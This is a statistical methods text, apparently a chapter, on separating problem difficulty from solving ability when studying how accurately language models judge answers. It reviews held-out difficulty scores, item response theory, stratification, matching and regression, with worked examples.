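Human difficulty labels track model failure rates more closely when the problems cover a wider range. Bao and colleagues took 500 problems from each of two collections of competition mathematics, HARP and E2H-AMC, and measured each problem's difficulty as the share of eight models that failed it. This share correlated with the human labels at 0.354 on HARP and 0.535 on E2H-AMC, so problems with the same label can still differ a great deal in how many models fail them.

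Asking the model to rate each problem is easy, but the ratings are often poor. In *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026), 38 models answered 60 graduate-level economics problems and, in separate calls, rated their difficulty from 1 to 10 without solving them. The ratings correlated at only −0.185 with accuracy. The models could pick out the hardest problems but barely distinguished among the rest. They answered 67 percent correctly in the quarter they rated easiest, 68 percent in the next, 59 percent in the third and 38 percent in the hardest.

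Self-ratings did better in the study by Bao and colleagues, where their correlation with the share of other models that failed a problem was 0.466 on HARP and 0.390 on E2H-AMC. This may be partly because a failure rate across several models is more stable than one model's own accuracy.

Even an accurate self-rating would partly reflect what the model knows, so it would have the same problem as the model's pass rate. Akimitsu faced a similar issue after adding an irrelevant passage to each economics problem. The passage lowered accuracy by 12 points, yet the models rated the altered problems 0.18 points easier on the ten-point scale (a difference that could be due to chance). Adjusting for a rating that the passage had changed would have removed part of the passage's effect from the estimate, so Akimitsu used only ratings of the original problems. Training a model to solve a problem may also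 change how hard it rates that problem, so a study of the training's effect on judging shouldn't adjust for the new rating.

### Other models' results

The average pass rate of other models measures shared difficulty, the part of a problem's difficulty that is common to many models. The tested model's own result must stay out of the average. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* gives the standard definition, which leaves out one model at a time. For a tested model m and a problem i, the score is

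d(m, i) = (number of other models that solved i) / (number of other models)

A higher score means an easier problem. The study had four models, so each problem's score was 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

An invented example shows what goes wrong if the difficulty measure includes the tested model's own result. Suppose three other models attempt each problem, and the tested model judges answers more accurately when more of them solve the problem. At every level of difficulty, it is also 10 points more accurate on problems it solved itself.

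| Other models that solved the problem | Verdicts right, tested model failed | Verdicts right, tested model solved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 50% | 60% |
| 1 of 3 | 60% | 70% |
| 2 of 3 | 70% | 80% |
| 3 of 3 | 80% | 90% |

With the held-out score, the gap is 10 points in every row. If the researchers counted all four models instead, the gap would disappear among problems that one, two or three of them solved. For example, when two of the four solved a problem, either the tested model failed it and two others solved it, or the tested model solved it and only one other did. The verdicts are right 70 percent of the time in both cases. If there had been no gap to begin with, counting all four models would have produced one of −10 points.

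The √(x + 2) problem is a real example. Bao and colleagues list its difficulty as 0.125 because one of their eight models, Qwen3-8B itself, failed it. The other seven solved it, so the held-out failure rate is zero. For their main analyses, they also leave out the model they are testing, because including it "could create a mechanical association".

A single result matters less in a larger pool. Among 100 models, it changes the average by only one percentage point.

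Researchers should also leave the answers that the judge will assess out of the difficulty score. Otherwise, the judge would see only correct answers to problems that every model solved and only incorrect answers to problems that none solved. The way difficulty is scored would then make the share of correct answers differ between difficulty levels.

The average measures shared difficulty better when it includes more models and when those models agree more closely. In the four-model study, the models' correlations with each other range from 0.40 to 0.52. If we treat the models as repeated measurements of the same difficulty, the Spearman–Brown formula gives an average of three models a reliability of about 0.67 to 0.76. At a correlation of 0.46, the average would need 23 models to reach a reliability of 0.95.

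Difficulty rankings also depend on which models are used. Bao and colleagues divided their eight models into two groups of four in all 35 possible ways and compared the two groups' difficulty rankings each time. The median correlation was 0.818 on E2H-AMC but only 0.463 on HARP. By the same formula, an average of all eight models would have a reliability of about 0.90 on E2H-AMC and 0.63 on HARP. Researchers therefore can't assume that a pool of models that ranks difficulty reliably on one test will do so on another, even when both contain competition mathematics, as these do.

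Held-out scores also show that sorting problems by whether a model solved them leaves a lot of variation in difficulty within each group. Among the problems a model solved, Bao and colleagues found that other models failed more often on those whose reworded versions the model answered less consistently, with correlations of 0.423 on HARP and 0.550 on E2H-AMC.

### Item response theory

An average pass rate depends on which models attempted the problem. If half of a group of strong models solve problem A and half of a group of weak models solve problem B, both problems have a pass rate of 50 percent, though A is harder. *Item response theory* accounts for this by estimating each model's ability and each problem's difficulty together. Psychologists developed it for human tests, where an "item" is a test question.

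The simplest version is the one-parameter or Rasch model. Cui, Debelak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Something Hard(er)?*, write it as

P(model i solves problem j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − bⱼ)))

Here θᵢ is the model's ability and bⱼ is the problem's difficulty, both on the same scale. Difficulty is the only parameter that describes each problem. When ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50 percent chance of solving the problem. The chance rises to 73 percent when ability is one unit higher and 88 percent when it is two units higher, and it falls to 27 and 12 percent when ability is one and two units lower. Software finds the values of θ and b that best fit the full record of which models solved which problems.

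If the strong models in the example have an ability of 2 and the weak ones −1, then A has a difficulty of 2 and B a difficulty of −1. A model with an ability of 0.5 would have an 18 percent chance of solving A and an 82 percent chance of solving B.

When every model has attempted every problem, the one-parameter model ranks problems in the same order as their average pass rates. It improves on average pass rates when some models haven't attempted some problems. The estimate of b must still exclude the tested model's results, for the same reason as before.

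A high b doesn't always mean that a problem requires more skill. Cui and colleagues fitted the formula to the results of 5,000 models on GSM8K. About 1 percent of the questions they checked seemed to have a faulty reference answer, and these came out 3.7 units harder than the others. A model with a 90 percent chance of solving an ordinary question would have only an 18 percent chance of getting credit for one of these.

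Faulty reference answers can also link solving and judging. If the same faulty answer is used to grade both a model's solution and its verdict on someone else's answer, a model that gets both right will lose credit for both.

A two-parameter version adds *discrimination*, which is how sharply a problem separates stronger models from weaker ones. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) suggests that this parameter could reduce the influence of questions with wrong reference answers on estimates of a model's ability.

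Both versions assume that a more able model has a better chance of solving every problem, an assumption that real models don't fit neatly. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two models, OpenBuddy and Smaug, whose totals differed by only seven correct answers out of 5,761. OpenBuddy did better on questions about the order of adjectives, while Smaug was stronger on logic puzzles with three objects.

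Luo and colleagues add a term that separates a problem's general difficulty from how well it suits a particular model. They place every model and problem on a two-dimensional map and lower the predicted chance of success as the distance between the model and the problem grows.

### What a noisy score leaves behind

Comparing problems with the same difficulty score removes only the differences that the score captures. In the earlier example with a 25-point gap, solving had no effect on judging, and the gap disappeared once we separated the 100 easy problems from the 100 hard ones. If the difficulty score instead misclassifies a fifth of the easy problems and a fifth of the hard ones, the "easy" group contains 80 easy problems and 20 hard ones, and the "hard" group contains the reverse.

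| Label | Verdicts right, solved problems | Verdicts right, unsolved problems | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 67.8 of 78 (87%) | 14.2 of 22 (65%) | 22 points |
| Hard | 28.2 of 42 (67%) | 29.8 of 58 (51%) | 16 points |

Most of the gap remains, although the true effect is zero. Each group still mixes easy and hard problems, and the easy ones are more common among those solved. Even if only 5 percent of the labels were wrong, gaps of about 10 and 5 points would remain. A researcher who trusted the labels would conclude that difficulty explains only part of the link and that solving ability explains the rest.

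Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate the same mistake with ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, which both rise on hot days. In 120 simulated days, the two correlated at 0.49. Adjusting for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02. Adjusting instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, reduced it only to 0.33, which was still highly significant. In 10,000 repeats of the simulation, adjusting for the ratings left a false link 92 percent of the time.

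A larger sample makes the mistake more likely, because even a small leftover link becomes statistically significant. With 30,000 observations, correlations of only 0.2 and a reliability of 0.8, which psychologists usually consider acceptable, the false positive rate is 25 percent instead of the intended 5 percent. The rate is usually highest when reliability is between 0.3 and 0.7. Most of the single-set-up results that Li and Ni measured fall in that range.

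Researchers can estimate the effect of difficulty better by including the score's unreliability in the analysis. In the example, the labelled groups account for only 9 of the 25 points. If a share e of the labels is wrong in each half, the labels capture (1 − 2e)² of the effect of difficulty. With a fifth wrong, they capture 36 percent, so the full effect is 9 / 0.36 = 25 points, which is the whole gap.

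This correction depends on knowing the error rate. A researcher who assumed that only a tenth of the labels were wrong would calculate 9 / 0.64 = 14 points and mistakenly attribute the other 11 to something else. Two sets of labels can help estimate the rate. If each set has a fifth of its labels wrong and the errors are unrelated, the sets will disagree on 32 percent of the problems. If a tenth are wrong, they will disagree on 18 percent. Models from the same family may make the same errors, which would make the labels look more reliable than they are.

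When researchers don't know the reliability, Westfall and Yarkoni recommend repeating the analysis over a range of assumed values to see whether the conclusion changes. Li and Ni applied the textbook correction for unreliability, which divides a correlation by the square root of the product of the two scores' estimated reliabilities, to two measures of how hard images are to classify. In 70 of 100 image categories, the corrected correlation was above 1 or below −1, which is impossible. Dividing by reliability estimates had inflated the result, because some of them were close to zero. Li and Ni advise correcting only when both reliabilities are clearly above zero.

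Even a precise score can miss part of the confounding, because all the measures above concern how hard a problem is to solve, not how hard it is to judge the answer shown with it. The share of other judges that assess the same answer correctly would directly measure the difficulty of judging.

### Whether the adjustment removes the cause

A critic might object that no problem is hard in itself. In the tangent example, not knowing the signs of sine and cosine could make a model both fail the problem and miss the mistake in someone else's solution. On this view, "hard for this model" only means that the model lacks the knowledge. Researchers who compare problems of equal difficulty would then hold this lack of knowledge constant and conclude that it has no effect.

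This objection to using the model's own pass rate is sound, and it partly applies to self-ratings. Psychologists face the same risk when they study how well people monitor their own thinking. *Confounding in Studies on Metacognition* (Paulewicz, Siedlecka and Koculak, 2020) shows that adjusting for people's performance on a task, or analysing correct and incorrect trials separately, may fail to remove confounding and can add bias. One way to add bias is to adjust for a *mediator*, a step through which the cause produces its effect, such as the answer a judge works out for itself.

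The objection is much weaker against a held-out score. Suppose 60 percent of other models solve each of two problems. The tested model nearly always solves the first, because it has seen many like it, and nearly always fails the second. The two problems have the same shared difficulty, so adjusting for it doesn't remove the difference in how often the tested model solves them. Researchers can then check whether the model also judges answers to the first problem more accurately than answers to the second.

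Such differences are common enough to study. OpenBuddy and Smaug would look almost identical by total score alone. *ReasonBENCH* (2025), which measures how stable models' results are, also lists item difficulty and which items suit which system among the main sources of variation in scores.

Part of the objection remains because models can share gaps in knowledge. If nearly all of them lack the same fact, problems that require it will have high shared difficulty. Comparing these problems only with one another discards the evidence that knowing the fact would have improved both solving and judging.

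The adjusted gap can therefore be smaller than the original even when solving accounts for the whole gap. In the earlier table, the gap fell from 25 to 11 points when the model's chances of solving problems in the two halves of the test went from 90 and 30 percent to 80 and 40 percent. Comparing only problems of equal shared difficulty can narrow the range of solving chances in the same way. The 14-point drop would then not measure how much of the gap difficulty produced on its own.

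The choice of reference models affects how much the adjustment removes. Models closely related to the tested model may have learned from much the same data and so share some of its particular strengths and weaknesses. Adjusting for their results would then remove some of the model-specific knowledge that the researchers want to study. Very different models avoid this, but their results may poorly predict which problems are hard for models like the tested one. Calculating the score from several pools of reference models would show whether the conclusion depends on this choice.

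Knowledge doesn't explain all of what remains after the adjustment either. Luo and colleagues compared two versions of Mistral 7B on 250 questions about humorous misspellings of names. One answered 109 correctly and the other 113, but the first did about 30 points better when the correct option was A, and the second did about 35 points better when it was C. A preference for certain letters could produce this pattern. If a model has the same preference when it chooses between two answers labelled A and B, its solving and judging could be linked even among equally hard problems and without any knowledge of the subject.

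## Comparing problems of equal difficulty

With a held-out difficulty score, researchers can compare a model's verdicts on solved and unsolved problems that are equally hard for other models. They can group problems by difficulty, pair solved and unsolved problems of similar difficulty, or include difficulty as a variable in a regression.

### Stratification

A *difficulty stratum* is a group of problems with similar difficulty scores. Researchers score each problem's difficulty using other models' attempts, divide the problems into strata, calculate the solved–unsolved gap within each stratum, and average the gaps. Here is an invented example with one model and 300 problems.

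| Stratum | Verdicts right, solved problems | Verdicts right, unsolved problems | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 81 of 90 (90%) | 8 of 10 (80%) | 10 points |
| Medium | 40 of 50 (80%) | 35 of 50 (70%) | 10 points |
| Hard | 6 of 10 (60%) | 45 of 90 (50%) | 10 points |
| All | 127 of 150 (85%) | 88 of 150 (59%) | 26 points |

The gap is 26 points overall but only 10 within each difficulty level. The other 16 points arise because the solved problems are mostly easy and the unsolved ones are mostly hard.

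The Mantel–Haenszel formula is the usual way to combine strata. Medical researchers use it to combine results from several hospitals, as *Analysis of multicenter clinical trials with very low event rates* describes. In stratum j, let a be the number of solved problems with a right verdict, b solved with a wrong verdict, c unsolved with a right verdict, d unsolved with a wrong verdict, and n the total. Then

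combined odds ratio = sum of (aⱼdⱼ / nⱼ) / sum of (bⱼcⱼ / nⱼ)

The *odds* are the number of right verdicts for each wrong one. For easy problems, they are 81/9 = 9 if solved and 8/2 = 4 if unsolved, which gives an odds ratio of 2.25. Across the three strata, the formula gives a combined odds ratio of (1.62 + 6.00 + 2.70) / (0.72 + 3.50 + 1.80) = 1.71. Without strata, it would be 3.89. The formula uses the same products as partial gamma, the measure Nyberg recommended for memory tests, but divides them by n to keep large strata from dominating the result.

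*Applications of simple and accessible methods for meta-analysis involving rare events* points out that the weights depend on what is being averaged. For a gap in percentage points, each stratum's weight is the number of solved problems times the number of unsolved ones, divided by the total number of problems in the stratum. The weights here are 9, 25 and 9, so the medium stratum gets 58 percent of the weight even though it contains a third of the problems.

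Stratifying also makes the estimate less certain. The unadjusted gap of 26 points has a 95 percent interval of about 16 to 36. The adjusted gap of 10 points has an interval of about −3 to 23, so 300 problems are too few to rule out zero. Doing so would take more than 500 problems in the same proportions.

The choice of weights matters when the gap differs between strata. Suppose the gap were 0 points on easy problems, 10 on medium ones and 30 on hard ones. The average would be 12 points with Mantel–Haenszel weights, 21 when weighting by the number of unsolved problems, and 5 when weighting by the number of solved ones. Each average is correct for a different set of problems. *On the collapsibility of measures of effect in the counterfactual causal framework* notes more generally that an average of stratum effects estimates the overall effect only with suitable weights. Publishing the gap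 for every stratum lets readers choose their own weights.

Odds ratios can also change after stratifying by difficulty even when difficulty isn't a confounder. Suppose half the problems are easy and half are hard, and a model solves half of each, so difficulty can't confound the comparison. Its verdicts are right on 90 percent of solved and 50 percent of unsolved easy problems, and on 50 percent of solved and 10 percent of unsolved hard ones. The odds ratio is 9 in each half but only 5.4 when the halves are combined, while the gap in accuracy between solved and unsolved problems is 40 points throughout. The change in the odds ratio is therefore a poor measure of how much difficulty was responsible for, and the change in the gap is a better one.

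Broad strata still mix easier and harder problems. If difficulty is spread evenly and solving and judging accuracy both change at a constant rate with it, k equal strata leave 1/k² of the covariance that difficulty produces. Two strata leave a quarter of it, and four leave about 6 percent. Beyond four or five strata, errors in the difficulty score usually matter more than the width of the strata.

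### When nearly every problem is solved

If the model solved every problem in a stratum, there are no unsolved ones to compare them with, so the stratum adds nothing to either sum in the Mantel–Haenszel formula. A stratum in which every verdict is right also adds nothing to the sums for the odds ratio. According to the article on multicentre trials, such exclusions reduce statistical power and can bias the result when many patients are affected.

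Strata in which the model solves nearly every problem also contribute little. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5 failed about 10 of the 400 GSM8K problems on each run. Divided evenly among five strata, that leaves about two unsolved problems in each, and judging accuracy on two problems can only be 0, 50 or 100 percent. Even without strata, comparing 390 solved problems with 10 unsolved ones carries about the same weight as comparing 20 of each, so the other 360 problems add almost nothing.

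On MATH, the published scores imply about 120 solved and 280 unsolved problems per run, enough to divide into several difficulty levels. But if GPT-5 solved about 99 percent of the problems, as other results suggest, only about four were unsolved.

Difficulty scores often cluster at the extremes. *Knowing the Rules, Applying the Rules* (2026) tested six models on 2,492 questions about Bazi, a traditional Chinese system of fortune-telling. All six answered 1,118 of the questions correctly, and none answered 204 correctly. If the questions for one model are grouped by how many of the other five solved them, the easiest group contains the 1,118 questions and any that this model alone got wrong. The hardest group contains the 204 questions and any that this model alone got right. In both groups, solved and unsolved questions can be compared only by using the questions on which this model differed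 from all the others.

Researchers can avoid most of this waste by choosing problems that about half of the other models solve. The result then applies to problems of medium difficulty, which may not be the ones for which people most need a judge.

### Matching

Matching replaces strata with pairs. For each problem the model failed, researchers look for one it solved that has

- nearly the same held-out difficulty,
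- the same topic,
- an answer of the same correctness, so that a right answer is paired with a right one and a wrong answer with a wrong one.

Researchers who match problems by difficulty discard unsolved problems that have no close match, and any solved problems left over. Also matching the answers on correctness prevents a lenient judge from producing a gap between solved and unsolved problems merely because the unsolved ones come with more wrong answers. Using answers written by the same model is safer still.

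Suppose this yields 40 pairs. Both verdicts are right in 18 pairs and both are wrong in 4. In 12 pairs only the verdict on the solved problem is right, and in 6 only the verdict on the unsolved one. The gap is (12 − 6) / 40, or 15 points. The 22 pairs with matching results don't affect the difference, so the usual test (McNemar's) uses only the other 18. Chance alone would split 18 pairs at least as unevenly as 12 to 6 about 24 percent of the time, so even a 15-point gap would be weak evidence.

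The Mantel–Haenszel formula gives the same comparison if each pair is its own stratum. A pair adds 1/2 to the numerator if only the solved problem was judged correctly, 1/2 to the denominator if only the unsolved problem was, and nothing otherwise. The odds ratio is 12/6 = 2.

Matching pairs each unsolved problem with a solved one, so it estimates the gap at the difficulty of the problems the model fails. This helps anyone who wants to know whether learning to solve those problems would improve the model's verdicts on them. However, matches are scarcest at that difficulty, because the model solves few hard problems.

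Two problems with the same difficulty score can differ in other ways. For example, errors may be easier to spot in a geometry problem than in a probability problem. Pairing problems within topics removes that difference. But it also removes the effect of topic knowledge, which may be why a model that is good at geometry and bad at probability both solves and judges geometry problems well. The result then covers only differences between problems within a topic. Running the analysis with and without the topic requirement would show how much the result depends on it.

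### Parallel problems

Researchers can write a matching problem instead of searching for one. A *parallel problem* tests the same skill at the same difficulty with different details, as tan 330° does for tan 315°. Using the model's record on the parallel problem to predict its verdict on the original doesn't remove the effect of difficulty, because the parallel problem is as hard as the original.

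In the example with 100 easy and 100 hard problems, suppose every problem has a parallel version that the model is equally likely to solve. If we sort the verdicts by whether the model solved the parallel version, the solved group again consists mostly of easy problems, and the gap is again 25 points, even though the example has no transfer.

What parallel problems can test is whether the link is specific to the very problem the model solved. Let p be the chance of solving the original, p′ the chance of solving its parallel version, and q the chance of judging the original's answer correctly. If the average solving rate is the same for both versions, then

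gap using the original − gap using the parallel version = Cov(p − p′, q) / (p̄(1 − p̄))

If the two gaps are equal, solving the original problem predicts the verdict no better than solving a similar one. The link then comes from what the two problems share, such as their difficulty or the knowledge they require. If the gap is larger for the original problem, something specific to that problem contributes to the link.

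Neither result settles whether transfer occurs. A model that learns the signs of sine and cosine may get better at solving both tangent problems and at judging answers to both. The two gaps could then be equal even though learning to solve the problem improved the model's judging. A larger gap for the original could mean that the judge compares answers with its own, but it could also come from ambiguous wording or a faulty reference answer that affects only one of the two problems.

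Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, built 30 pairs of mechanics problems, each with a valid version and a version made impossible by changing one value or assumption. In one pair, the loads must lift the left end of a beam off its support, but the impossible version includes a gauge reading that puts that end lower. The models could answer a problem or report that it couldn't be solved. Rejecting an impossible problem isn't the same as judging someone's answer, but both require a model to evaluate something it is shown. Nobody can solve the impossible version, so a model's solving record can only come from the valid one.

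Four of the 14 models solved all 30 valid versions and two solved none, so only eight allow a comparison. These figures are derived from the published counts.

| Model | Impossible version rejected, valid version solved | Impossible version rejected, valid version unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5 | 26 of 28 | 2 of 2 |
| Opus 5 | 22 of 29 | 1 of 1 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 25 of 26 | 4 of 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16 of 18 | 12 of 12 |
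| Opus 4.8 | 5 of 25 | 2 of 5 |
| Sonnet 5 | 1 of 16 | 2 of 14 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10 of 19 | 10 of 11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17 of 20 | 5 of 10 |
| All | 122 of 181 (67%) | 38 of 59 (64%) |

Seven of the eight models rejected a smaller share of impossible problems when they had solved the valid version. The pooled row does not show this because the models that solved more also tended to reject more. With each model as a stratum, the Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio is 0.57, compared with 1.14 for the pooled counts.

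The pairs come from only five types of problem, and some types are hard to solve but have an obvious flaw in their impossible versions, so the results don't show that solving ability makes models worse at noticing impossible problems. On a separate set of valid problems, Gemini 3.8 Flash solved none of the five about a strip that snaps under load and all five about a disk fitted tightly on a shaft. It rejected five of the six impossible strip problems and none of the impossible disk problems. Comparing only problems of the same type would remove these differences between types, but it would leave very few comparisons.

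The response format also affected the verdicts. Opus 5 pointed out the flaw in all seven impossible problems it failed to reject, but still marked them as solved. In a later run it rejected only 12 of the 30. It rejected all 30 when it could choose "flawed" and was asked for the type of defect.

### Regression with random effects

A regression can use every verdict from every model at once. A common form is

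log-odds that model m's verdict on item i is right = α + βsₘᵢ + uᵢ + vₘ

Here sₘᵢ is 1 if model m solved the problem and 0 if it didn't, uᵢ is higher for items that are easier to judge, and vₘ is higher for better judges. Both uᵢ and vₘ are *random effects*, meaning the software treats them as draws from bell-shaped distributions centred on zero. The number of interest is β, and eᵝ is the odds ratio for solved compared with unsolved problems.

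Yang and Wang fitted a simpler model of this type, the one-parameter formula of item response theory with each problem's difficulty as a random effect, to 25 valid problems that they used only to measure solving. Difficulty had a standard deviation of 0.79. Sonnet 5's estimated ability was 0.03, so its chance of success would be 51 percent on a problem of average difficulty and 32 percent on one a standard deviation harder. Opus 5 solved all 25 problems. No finite ability would fit that record best, so its estimate of 3.89 depends on their prior assumption that extreme abilities are unlikely. Yang and Wang say the model describes difficulty and ability and doesn't replace comparing models on the same problems. The model also has no term linking solving to rejection, so it shows how to include item effects but doesn't estimate how much they confound the relationship between the two.

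Item effects are worth including in studies of judging. *AMEL* (2026), which examines how earlier messages bias a model's judgments, found that differences between items accounted for 6.6 percent of the variance, compared with 2.6 percent for differences between models.

An item random effect doesn't by itself remove confounding by difficulty. The estimate relies on the assumption that the item effect, uᵢ, is unrelated to whether models solved the problem. If hard problems are also hard to judge, that assumption is false, and β, the coefficient on solving, absorbs part of the effect of difficulty.

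An item random effect absorbs more of the differences in item difficulty when each item has more verdicts. The estimate of β combines comparisons between models on the same item with comparisons between items, and only the comparisons between items confound solving with item difficulty. In the linear version of the model, these comparisons keep a share of their weight equal to 1 minus the reliability of an item's average. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) fitted an item random effect to data on whether judges changed their verdicts when the prompt changed, and found a correlation of 0.17 between results for the same item. At that correlation, comparisons between items would keep 55 percent of their weight with 4 judges per item, 25 percent with 15 and 5 percent with 100.

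Item difficulty can't confound a comparison between groups that contain the same items. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, every model judged every item, so differences between items couldn't explain differences between models. Researchers can't put the same problems in both the solved and unsolved groups, because the models' own attempts determine which group each problem falls into.

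The remedy is to add two variables to the regression: the held-out difficulty score and whether the answer shown is right. The random effect then only needs to account for what those two variables don't explain. Any error in the difficulty score still leaves some confounding in β.

Unlike matching, regression keeps problems that have no close counterpart, but it assumes that its formula holds at every difficulty. The version above assumes a constant odds ratio. In the worked table, the odds ratio falls from 2.25 on easy problems to 1.5 on hard ones, although the gap is always 10 points. If the model had failed only easy problems, the regression would still give one number for all difficulties, and its output would not show that the estimate for hard problems was extrapolated from easy ones.

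### Judging at each level of difficulty

Zhou and colleagues ran the largest study to stratify judging by difficulty. They used 12 benchmarks with 4,444 problems: 2,347 in mathematics, 1,196 testing college-level knowledge and 901 testing reasoning in natural language. Fifteen models (GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters) solved the problems and judged answers from all 15.

Each model attempted each problem 64 times, and a problem's difficulty score is its average pass rate across all 15 models, a total of 960 attempts. Zhou and colleagues divided the problems into four equal groups by this score and calculated each judge's true positive and true negative rates in each group.

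The true positive rate rose steadily from the hardest group to the easiest, in all three subjects and for every family of models. The true negative rate showed no clear trend. Judges therefore rejected a larger share of correct answers when problems were hard, but didn't consistently accept a larger share of incorrect ones. In mathematics, the pattern was the same with a much larger judge, Qwen3-235B, and with two other judging prompts, one of which told the judge to solve the problem first.

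Unlike the other models, Qwen3-8B-Thinking and Qwen3-32B-Thinking, which reason at length before answering, caught more wrong answers on easier problems as well as accepting more right ones.

We would expect the pattern in the other models if judges compare answers with their own. On an open-ended mathematics problem, a judge that has reached a wrong answer will reject a correct one, but it will usually reject other wrong answers too. Failing to solve the problem would then lower the true positive rate without changing the true negative rate. If hard problems merely made judges stricter, the true negative rate should rise.

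However, judges must do more than compare answers with their own. A judge that did nothing else would accept a wrong answer only if it had made the same mistake, but Qwen2.5-72B accepted most of Qwen3-32B's wrong mathematics answers.

In one of their examples, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and then Bob moves a random ball to hers. The task is to find the probability that the bags end up with the same contents. Bob chooses from six balls, two of which are the colour Alice moved, so the answer is 2/6, or 1/3. When GPT-4o was shown a correct solution, it calculated 1/5 itself and rejected the solution. The models' average pass rate on this problem was 7.5 percent.

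The model that checked GPT-4o's reasoning found a mistake of this kind in 39.1 percent of GPT-4o's wrongful rejections on hard problems, so faulty solving may explain only a minority of them.

Zhou and colleagues then calculated the correlation across models between solving accuracy and balanced accuracy in judging. The correlation was strong in every subject when they included all problems. They repeated the calculation within narrower bands of difficulty.

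On medium problems, which the models solved 40 to 50 percent of the time on average, the relationship between solving ability and balanced accuracy in judging was nearly linear, with a correlation above 0.9. On hard problems, with pass rates of 10 to 30 percent, the relationship was weaker and uneven. Balanced accuracy in mathematics levelled off at about 65 percent, and in the other two subjects it barely rose with solving ability. On hard reasoning problems, solving ability was almost no help in predicting judging ability. In one band of hard mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B solved about 60 percent and Qwen2.5-72B about 40 percent, but both had a balanced accuracy of about 70 percent.

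The link between solving and judging also weakened on easy problems. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of the easiest mathematics problems, yet their balanced accuracy in judging differed by about 10 points. Nearly identical solving scores can't explain such a difference. Solving scores still varied widely on hard problems, so the levelling-off there has a different cause.

With 15 models, these correlations are imprecise. The 95 percent interval runs from about 0.72 to 0.97 for a correlation of 0.9, and from about 0.60 to 0.95 for one of 0.85, the reported upper limit for easy and hard problems. Both intervals are too narrow, because several of the models belong to the same family. The near-zero correlation on hard reasoning problems differs more clearly from the other correlations than they differ from one another.

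Even when the problems are grouped by difficulty, the correlation compares different models rather than judgments within one model. Differences in general ability could produce the correlation of 0.9 on medium problems even if each model judged equally well on the problems it solved and those it failed. The true positive rates describe single models, but they compare easy problems with hard ones, so they show the effect of difficulty without separating it from the effect of solving.

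The difficulty score also includes the models under test. Each model contributes a fifteenth of the score, so one that always solves a problem raises the score by 0.067 compared with one that never does. That can move the problem into another band when the bands are 0.1 wide. The judged answers come from the same 64 attempts used to calculate the score.

One of their checks suggests that this overlap didn't create the main trends. They scored difficulty again using only how much eight answers from Qwen2.5-3B disagreed:

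difficulty = −(sum of pⱼ log pⱼ) / log 8

where pⱼ is the share of attempts that gave answer j. Eight identical answers score 0, eight different ones score 1, and an even split between two answers scores 1/3. For the other 14 models, this score doesn't use their own results. It is crude, since a problem that Qwen2.5-3B always gets wrong in the same way counts as easy, but the trends in the true positive rate and in the correlations remained.

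Zhou and colleagues already have the data needed for a within-model comparison. For each of the 15 models, they have 64 attempts at every problem and the model's verdicts on answers from all the others. Anyone with those records could calculate difficulty scores without the tested model and check whether, within each narrow band of difficulty, that model judges more accurately on the problems it solves more often.

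## Comparing different models on the same problem

Sorting problems by difficulty requires a difficulty score. A quicker check, the *other-model control*, is to sort one model's verdicts by whether a different model solved each problem. The other model's success can't have helped the judging model assess an answer, so any gap between the two groups of verdicts must come from something the models have in common, chiefly the difficulty of the problems. If the other model's solving record predicts the verdicts as well as the judging model's own record does, shared difficulty is enough to explain the link between solving and judging.

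### Another model's record in the 25-point example

In the 25-point example, the model had a 90 percent chance of solving each easy problem and a 30 percent chance of solving each hard one. If a second model has the same chances, sorting the first model's verdicts by whether the second model solved the problem also gives a 25-point gap, so the second model's record predicts the verdicts as well as the first model's own record does.

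Now suppose the first model knows half the problems at each level better than the other half, with the averages unchanged.

| Problems | Chance of solving | Chance of a right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 50 easy, better known | 100% | 100% |
| 50 easy, less known | 80% | 80% |
| 50 hard, better known | 50% | 60% |
| 50 hard, less known | 10% | 40% |

The second model still solves 90 percent of the easy problems and 30 percent of the hard ones, and its strengths are unrelated to the first model's.

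| Record used to sort the first model's verdicts | Verdicts right, solved problems | Verdicts right, unsolved problems | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own | 99 of 120 (82.5%) | 41 of 80 (51%) | 31 points |
| The second model's | 96 of 120 (80%) | 44 of 80 (55%) | 25 points |

Shared difficulty accounts for 25 points, and the other 6 come from what the first model knows better than its difficulty level predicts.

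Subtracting the two gaps understates how much this knowledge matters among equally hard problems. Among the easy problems, the gap is 11 points with the model's own record and zero with the second model's. Among the hard problems, the gaps are 10 points and zero.

Researchers can get closer to those figures by using only the problems that exactly one of the two models solves. In this example, each model solves 30 problems that the other doesn't, 9 easy and 21 hard. The first model's verdicts are right on 67 percent of the problems only it solves and 57 percent of those only the second model solves. Difficulty can't explain this 10-point difference, because both groups contain the same mix of easy and hard problems. The difference still doesn't prove causal transfer, since the same knowledge can help with both solving and judging.

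### Predicting what a person will remember

Psychologists used the same logic to test how well people know their own memories. Nelson, Leonesio and colleagues (1986), in *A Comparison of Three Predictors of an Individual's Memory Performance*, had 168 students answer general-knowledge questions, such as "What is the capital of Chile?", until each had missed at least 12. The students ranked the missed questions by how likely they were to recognise the answer. Then, depending on their group, they chose the answers from several options, relearned them or identified them when they were briefly flashed.

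The researchers compared each student's own ranking, called the *feeling of knowing*, with two rankings based on other people. One used the share of people who had recalled each answer in an earlier study, and the other used the average feeling of knowing among people who had missed the question. They measured accuracy with gamma, which, like Yule's Q, compares agreeing and disagreeing pairs.

| Predictor | Correlation with the student's later performance | Pairs of questions in the right order |
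|---|---|---|
| Other people's recall rate | 0.38 | 69% |
| The student's own feeling of knowing | 0.28 | 64% |
| Other people's feeling of knowing | 0.12 | 56% |

The last column is calculated from the correlations and excludes ties. Other people's recall rates predicted a student's performance better than the student did, though the advantage was statistically significant in only two of the four groups, both of which had multiple-choice tests.

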